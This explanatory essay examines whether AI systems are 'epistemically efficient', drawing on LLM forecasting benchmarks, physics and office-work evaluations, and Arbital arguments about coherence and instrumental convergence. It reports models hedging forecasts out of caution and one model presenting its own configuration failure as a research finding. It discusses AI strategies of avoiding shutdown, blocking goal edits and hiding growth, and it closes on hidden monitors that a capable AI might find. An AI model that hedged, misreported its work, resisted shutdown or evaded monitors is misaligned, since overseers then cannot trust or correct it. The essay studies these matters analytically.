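Forecasting allows a direct test of epistemic efficiency, because researchers can compare a language model's probabilities with what later happens. They usually measure accuracy by the Brier score, the mean squared error from the example above, so lower is better. ForecastBench, the most widely used benchmark, takes its questions from prediction markets and from data sources such as economic statistics.

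*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a language model search the news and make separate forecasts, which another copy then reconciles. The forecasts were too cautious, often something like 60% when the evidence justified 85%. A correction called Platt scaling reduced this error by pushing forecasts away from 50%. The version used here raises the odds to the power $\sqrt{3}$, so that 70% becomes 81% and 30% becomes 19%. The exponent came from earlier research and was not fitted to these questions.

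The caution may come from training rather than a mistaken belief. Alur and colleagues suspect training on human feedback, and some models justified their answers by saying that they needed to be safe. A model that has learned to avoid sounding too sure might report 60% even when its information supports a more confident forecast. This is again the problem of the misread goal. The correction is still useful to someone who relies on the reported number, whatever caused the caution.

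A year later, another team from the same laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater tried the same correction on newer questions, using GPT-5.1 with web search. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), Platt scaling this time made the forecasts slightly worse, but other corrections improved them.

| Study and questions | Correction | Change in Brier score |
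|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, 498 questions | Platt scaling, exponent fixed in advance | −5.6% |
| Alur and colleagues, 498 questions | Platt scaling, fitted on a different set of questions | −3.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 1,587 questions | Platt scaling, exponent fixed in advance | +1.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 1,587 questions | Smallest change that makes related forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
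| Yuan and colleagues, 1,587 questions | Average of ten runs | −6.6% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 1,587 questions | A second model trained on earlier questions | −9.3% |

The two studies don't isolate the effect of newer models, because the correction started from an average of ten forecasts in the first and a single forecast in the second, and averaging tends to pull forecasts towards the middle. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a study that found the opposite bias, with leading models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Someone who has only heard that "language models hedge" therefore can't safely correct the next model's forecasts.

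The correction for consistency needs no record of past results. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two errors must add up to 20 points too high, whatever happens. Taking ten points off each lowers the total squared error from 0.34 to 0.32 if the bill passes, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it fails. An observer who knows nothing about the bill can improve the pair of forecasts for certain. (The improvement on either question alone isn't certain.)

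The trained model also read GPT-5.1's reasoning on a group of related questions and revised the forecasts together. Without the reasoning, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. It had learned only from questions that were settled before the test questions came out, so the result meets the standard for a correction that works on later cases. Its advantage over averaging ten runs could still be due to chance. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 itself to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every inconsistency but became 4% less accurate, so knowing that the estimates contained an error was not enough to fix it.

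In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* placed the best model behind superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, with a score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the models were being compared with human scores from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but this is a real weakness in the comparison.

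Even an undisputed tie would not make the models efficient relative to superforecasters. It would show the reverse, unless the two always agreed. If one forecaster says $p$, another says $q$, and the outcome is $y$, then

$$\frac{(p-y)^2 + (q-y)^2}{2} - \left(\frac{p+q}{2} - y\right)^2 = \frac{(p-q)^2}{4}.$$

The left side is the average of the two forecasters' squared errors minus the squared error of their average forecast. The right side is positive whenever they disagree. So if two forecasters are equally accurate overall and sometimes disagree, their average forecast is more accurate than either forecaster's own, and each can improve on the other's estimates.

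The same reasoning can apply when one forecaster is somewhat worse. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106, where lower is better. Alur and colleagues found that a combination of the two still scored better than the price alone. If they set the weights without using these outcomes, the prices were not efficient relative to someone with access to the system. The questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

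Beating a market outright is harder. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at ForecastBench questions for which forecasters received the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 scored worse than that price. None reliably beat it after adjustment for the number of tests, although one AI system and the superforecasters' median came close. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches and could not beat the betting market either.

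Tests on past events can also overstate a model's forecasting skill, because a web search may reveal the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as one reason to doubt claims of parity with superforecasters. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. They also ran their system on markets that were still open, where leaks are impossible, but only 64 of those markets closed in time for scoring.

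### Physics problems and office work

Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, but in many domains the only available standard is a human's answer, which may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and programming tools, gave the right final answer to 49.

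The first marking gave Astra a lower score. When the specialists rechecked several answers marked wrong, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each time the corrected solution agreed with Astra. Anyone who had predicted that Astra would get those problems wrong would have been relying on a faulty answer key. But people tend to recheck the key when an answer disagrees with it, so a mistake shared by Astra and a specialist could have gone unnoticed.

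The problem that Astra failed was an unusual one that showed a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Its author had started from the equation, so solving it was close to guessing, and the failure is weak evidence of a flaw in Astra's reasoning. None of the other four systems solved it either. Without web access, Astra failed three more problems, two of which it wrongly declared impossible.

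The same model did much worse at ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

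Any competent researcher could have suggested a higher limit, so Astra's plan was inefficient for the goal it had been given. It is far more believable that Astra made a mistake than that it was pursuing a different goal. Some of the other failures are harder to judge. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a clean one, but part of that difference may be house style that the examples didn't fully convey.

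Newer models still fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The physics problems had definite answers and stated nearly everything needed to find them. Epoch's tasks required the models to decide what was worth doing and to notice when something had gone wrong. A model's efficiency at one kind of work is therefore poor evidence of its efficiency at the other. Epoch did drop one basic charting task from its tests, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. A designer might still improve an acceptable chart, so a system can be good enough to take over a task well before it is efficient at it.

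## Choosing an assumption no stronger than the argument needs

A commenter on Arbital's efficiency page objected that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency. The commenter took the term to mean roughly "smarter in every way" than humans, but people usually worry about systems that are smarter in some ways. Efficiency is enough for many of the effects people discuss, though almost none require it.

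### Does anything important begin at efficiency?

The commenter could name only one thing that changes fundamentally when an AI becomes efficient, which is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. The safety problem and the economic value of AI don't change in kind at that point. Even if experts could still occasionally correct an AI's chemistry, it might do most of the world's chemistry, and it might also help someone make a poison.

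The commenter even thought that assuming an agent is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. One reason might be that an AI that understands people at least as well as we do won't misread an instruction in a way we could have foreseen, though it still might not care what we meant. An AI with gaps in its understanding can misread us and still be powerful enough for the mistake to matter.

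The same commenter defended comparisons between AI and corporations, arguing that getting an organization to pursue the right goals is similar to getting an AI to do so, and that some solutions may work for both. This argument doesn't depend on whether corporations are efficient, so showing that they are inefficient doesn't refute the comparison.

Someone replied that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that it gives a short answer to people who predict that a superintelligence will do something a human could improve on. But the same person conceded that it is often "overpowered as an assumption" for the conclusion being argued for. A skeptic has less to dispute if the same conclusion follows from a weaker assumption.

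The reply claimed that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This is too strong. On Arbital's ability scale, chess programs were superhuman for about ten years before they were efficient, and KataGo is superhuman at Go despite errors that an amateur can exploit. The claim is safer if efficiency in any domain counts, however narrow, but then it excludes very little, since even a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe qualifies.

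A comment under Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* makes a related complaint that Yudkowsky often describes problems as hard precisely for agents that are not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behavior. The commenter accuses him of switching between extremely powerful agents and agents that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others.

Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* gives some support for this. The page generally assumes instrumental efficiency, but it includes a note that the assumption is far more likely to be false during an AI's early growth. The strategies it lists for early growth include some of the behaviors that worry people most, such as avoiding shutdown, stopping programmers from editing the AI's goals and hiding how fast it is growing. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that an AI may be dangerous both during early growth and later,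 once it is efficient, but an argument about early growth would still have to work without assuming efficiency.

### What an AI needs in order to seek resources

A convergent instrumental strategy is one that serves very many different final goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares an AI that makes paperclips, one that makes diamonds and one that wants a button to stay pressed for as long as possible. Their goals have almost nothing in common, but all three can use more matter and energy. The button AI would use them to build fortresses around the button and store power for repairs.

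Arbital makes "very many" more precise using the set of all short computer programs that could serve as workable measures of how good an outcome is. A strategy is convergent if it seems to be part of the best findable plan for at least 90% of these programs. The threshold is arbitrary and nobody can carry out the count, but the definition explicitly allows exceptions. For example, an AI with a small, bounded goal and a penalty for side effects might take only the resources its task needs, though somebody would have to design it that way.

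An AI that deliberately seeks computing power has to understand that it is a program and that it achieves more of its goals when it runs on more hardware. It might also pick up the habit without understanding this, since training may reinforce whatever it did to get more hardware if its results then improve. To resist shutdown deliberately, an AI has to know about the off switch and be able to plan across different domains.

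None of this requires the AI to notice everything humans notice. According to Arbital, a "high-human" AI, one as good as exceptionally competent people, would probably see most of the strategies a human sees. It is often enough to assume a high-human AI rather than an efficient one.

Even less may be enough when there are several strategies to find. Suppose human experts could find ten ways for an AI to get more computing power, and the AI has a 30% chance of noticing each, independently of the others. On average it misses seven of the ten, so it is nowhere near efficient. But the chance that it notices at least one is

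$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

The real chance would be lower if a single blind spot could hide several of the ten at once.

Assuming efficiency does support stronger conclusions than assuming high-human ability. In Arbital's example, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer that faces no early opposition could get $10^{55}$ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reaches. If the maximizer is efficient, we should expect it to get at least that many, whatever strategy it uses, while a high-human AI might get far fewer.

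Assuming that an agent is efficient also helps us rule out strategies. A $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but an efficient agent won't buy it when a $400 ticket serves its goals better. We can't rule out that purchase for an agent that often misses cheaper tickets.

### Will optimization make an AI coherent?

An agent is coherent if its beliefs fit probability theory and its preferences fit expected utility theory. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argues that we shouldn't expect to be able to predict incoherent behavior in a highly optimized AI.

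His simplest example is a passenger who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. The passenger will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a preferred city. Starting in Berkeley, they take three rides and return to Berkeley with $150 less. A passenger who also wants to keep their money would have done better to stay in Berkeley.

A less obvious example comes from the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If $u_1$ and $u_5$ are the utilities of the two prizes, and getting nothing has utility 0, these preferences require

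$$u_1 > 0.9\,u_5 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.09\,u_5 > 0.1\,u_1.$$

Dividing the second inequality by 0.1 gives $0.9\,u_5 > u_1$, which contradicts the first.

This can cost money too. Suppose you have a 10% chance of reaching the final stage of a lottery, where a switch decides whether you get $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million. Beforehand, you pay a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If you reach the final stage, you pay another penny to set it back, so you have spent two pennies for the prize you would have had anyway. If you don't reach the final stage, you have wasted one penny.

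The argument then goes as follows.

1. Incoherence like this causes losses that the agent, its programmers or its training process can recognize.
2. Strong and general optimization tends to remove a behavior when a cheaply computed alternative is clearly better.
3. If humans can predict an incoherence, a capable agent can probably detect it too, and if it does enough damage to matter, it is worth removing.
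4. So humans should not expect to predict any large, damaging incoherence in such an agent.

Like efficiency, this conclusion concerns mistakes that humans can predict. But it covers far fewer of them, and noticing that $150 has been spent on pointless taxi rides takes only ordinary competence.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, which would take too much computation. An agent might assign a 30% probability to a difficult mathematical statement, then assign 60% to the statement and a lemma both being true, because the lemma suggested a proof. These probabilities are incoherent, since two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. But the agent hasn't done anything foolish, because it thought longer before giving the second answer.

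He also admits several loopholes:

- Training might produce a very capable AI while overlooking one kind of incoherence, if the AI's own efforts to improve itself also leave it alone.
- Some incoherence may do so little harm that removing it isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing power.
- Somebody might build a powerful system by running known algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware, while preventing it from modifying itself or creating other agents.
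- There may be something better than probability theory and expected utility theory that humans haven't discovered.

He therefore warns against safety plans that would fail if the assumption of coherence were false, unless there are other safeguards.

### Bales's objections

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) criticizes a bolder version of the argument, according to which AI at least as capable as humans will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because otherwise someone could offer it a series of trades that guaranteed a loss.

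Bales, a philosopher, doubts that avoiding such trades is worth the effort. On a board of three directors, majorities may prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each director has a consistent ranking. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, presumably because the inconsistency rarely hurts them or because voting has other advantages. An AI's inconsistent preferences likewise do no harm unless they lead to bad choices in practice. Someone could also exploit the AI by simply lying to it, and the effort of making its preferences consistent might be better spent teaching it about finance.

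An AI with inconsistent preferences might not want to fix them in a successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A. Because the original AI prefers C to A, it would see the successor as paying to make things worse.

These are good reasons to doubt perfect coherence, but they are weaker against Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns only damaging violations that humans can predict. Bales notes that the argument he attacks is less nuanced than Yudkowsky's own views. He also accepts a weaker conclusion, fairly close to Yudkowsky's, that optimization will push AI towards coherence, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

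Another of Bales's objections concerns continuity, one of the axioms used to derive expected utility theory. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion or smaller. This is strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Bales suggests that we could drop continuity from the model or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

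He also points out that some utility function fits any behavior. Our taxi passenger might value being in San Francisco at noon, San Jose at one and Berkeley at two. Learning that an AI maximizes expected utility therefore tells us nothing about what it will do unless we also know something about what it is likely to want. Programmers paying for the taxis will still try to stop the rides, even if some utility function fits them. But the objection does show that coherence alone can't establish that an AI will seek power.

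Rohin Shah had argued that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behavior, meaning behavior that consistently makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Grace (2021) disagreed in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argued for a "force" toward such behavior, which is a weaker claim than that every coherent AI must have such goals.

### Thornley on incomplete preferences

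The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to a different axiom, completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and adding $100 to either salary doesn't create one. The agent isn't indifferent between the jobs, because if it were, it would prefer whichever one paid the extra $100.

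Such an agent looks exploitable because it might swap the Paris job for the Rome job, and later swap back for the Paris job at $100 less. Thornley answers that the agent can refuse to choose any option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap. The agent has no preference between the Rome job and the Paris job at $100 less, so it doesn't give up anything it prefers by keeping the Rome job.

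One critic replied that this defense replaces completeness with other assumptions, and that the agent would still behave almost exactly like one that maximizes expected utility. Thornley agreed that the defense relies on other assumptions, including that the agent knows in advance what trades it will face, but answered that an agent with many such gaps in its preferences might behave quite differently. Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds if we only want to model an AI's behavior, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

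If Thornley is right, we can predict less from instrumental efficiency. An agent with incomplete preferences has no single measure $U$ of how well things go, so we sometimes can't say whether our strategy serves it better than its own strategy does. We can still predict that it won't take the Paris job at the lower salary when the same job is available at the higher one, but we can't use efficiency to predict whether it will choose Paris or Rome.

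### Results about agents with limited computing power

Mathematicians have also studied how agents should reason when they can't work out every consequence of their beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) shows how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. For example, if there is a 10% probability that the billionth digit of pi is 7, a share in that statement costs 10 cents.

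A trader in this theory is a computer program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. This is unrelated to efficiency in Yudkowsky's sense. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a procedure can set prices that no such trader can exploit. The procedure simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that their combined bets can make almost no profit.

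This is a close formal analogue of epistemic efficiency, with the traders as the observers. If a trader could keep predicting the direction of the errors, and the answers arrived soon enough to settle its bets, its profits would grow without bound. But the result holds only in the limit. A trader may win a million dollars before the prices improve, and the theorem gives no practical deadline for removing any particular bias. The procedure is also far too slow to use in practice.

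*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) offers a counterpart for choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects, the agent has to keep testing the recommended options, and may reject the hypothesis only if the rewards fall short of the predictions.

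Such an agent can't forever ignore a simple strategy that reliably delivers more than the agent expects from its own choices, so the theory resembles instrumental efficiency. But the agent learns by trying things repeatedly, which doesn't help with a decision it faces only once or a mistake it can't undo.

Both theories show that an agent can resist many kinds of predictable error without unlimited computing power. They don't show that training a neural network will produce such an agent, or that a real AI will be efficient relative to humans by any given date.

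### A rule for choosing

When we predict danger, we should assume the weakest ability that yields the conclusion. Arbital's pages suggest the following matches.

| Conclusion about an AI | Ability that is enough |
|---|---|
| It may use a tactic that surprises us | Weaker than humans overall, but capable of some unexpected moves |
| It may try to stop people from switching it off | Knows about the off switch and can plan across domains |
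| It will probably see a strategy that a competent human sees | High-human |
| It will see every opportunity that any human sees | Efficient |
| It may win from a very bad starting position | Strongly superhuman |

Suppose someone argues that an AI will resist shutdown because it will be efficient. A critic can respond by showing that the AI makes silly mistakes in its research. Those mistakes are a much weaker objection if the argument assumes only that the AI knows about its off switch and can plan.

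When we judge a safeguard, we should assume neither that the AI is efficient nor that it is inefficient. Suppose engineers hide a monitoring program and count on the AI not finding it. The safeguard may work for years and then fail when a more capable version finds the program. Keeping an AI incoherent on purpose carries a similar risk. Yudkowsky thinks it might be possible but difficult, because training and the AI's self-improvement could remove the incoherence.

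Suppose the engineers rely on deterrence instead. They make sure that an attack on humans would fail and leave the AI worse off, and they expect the AI to see that cooperation is the better plan. An efficient AI would see this if it were true, but a less capable one might overestimate its chances, attack anyway and do great harm before it lost.

The commenter who complained about Yudkowsky's switching between kinds of agent wanted control systems that work across a wide range of AI abilities. This is the right aim, but it may take a lot of resources, and some safeguards will still depend on what the AI can or can't do. For those safeguards, the engineers should state what the AI must be able or unable to do, and keep checking that this is still true. For example, if they have hidden a monitoring program, they can regularly ask a separate copy of the AI to look for it, and replace the program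 once the copy finds it.
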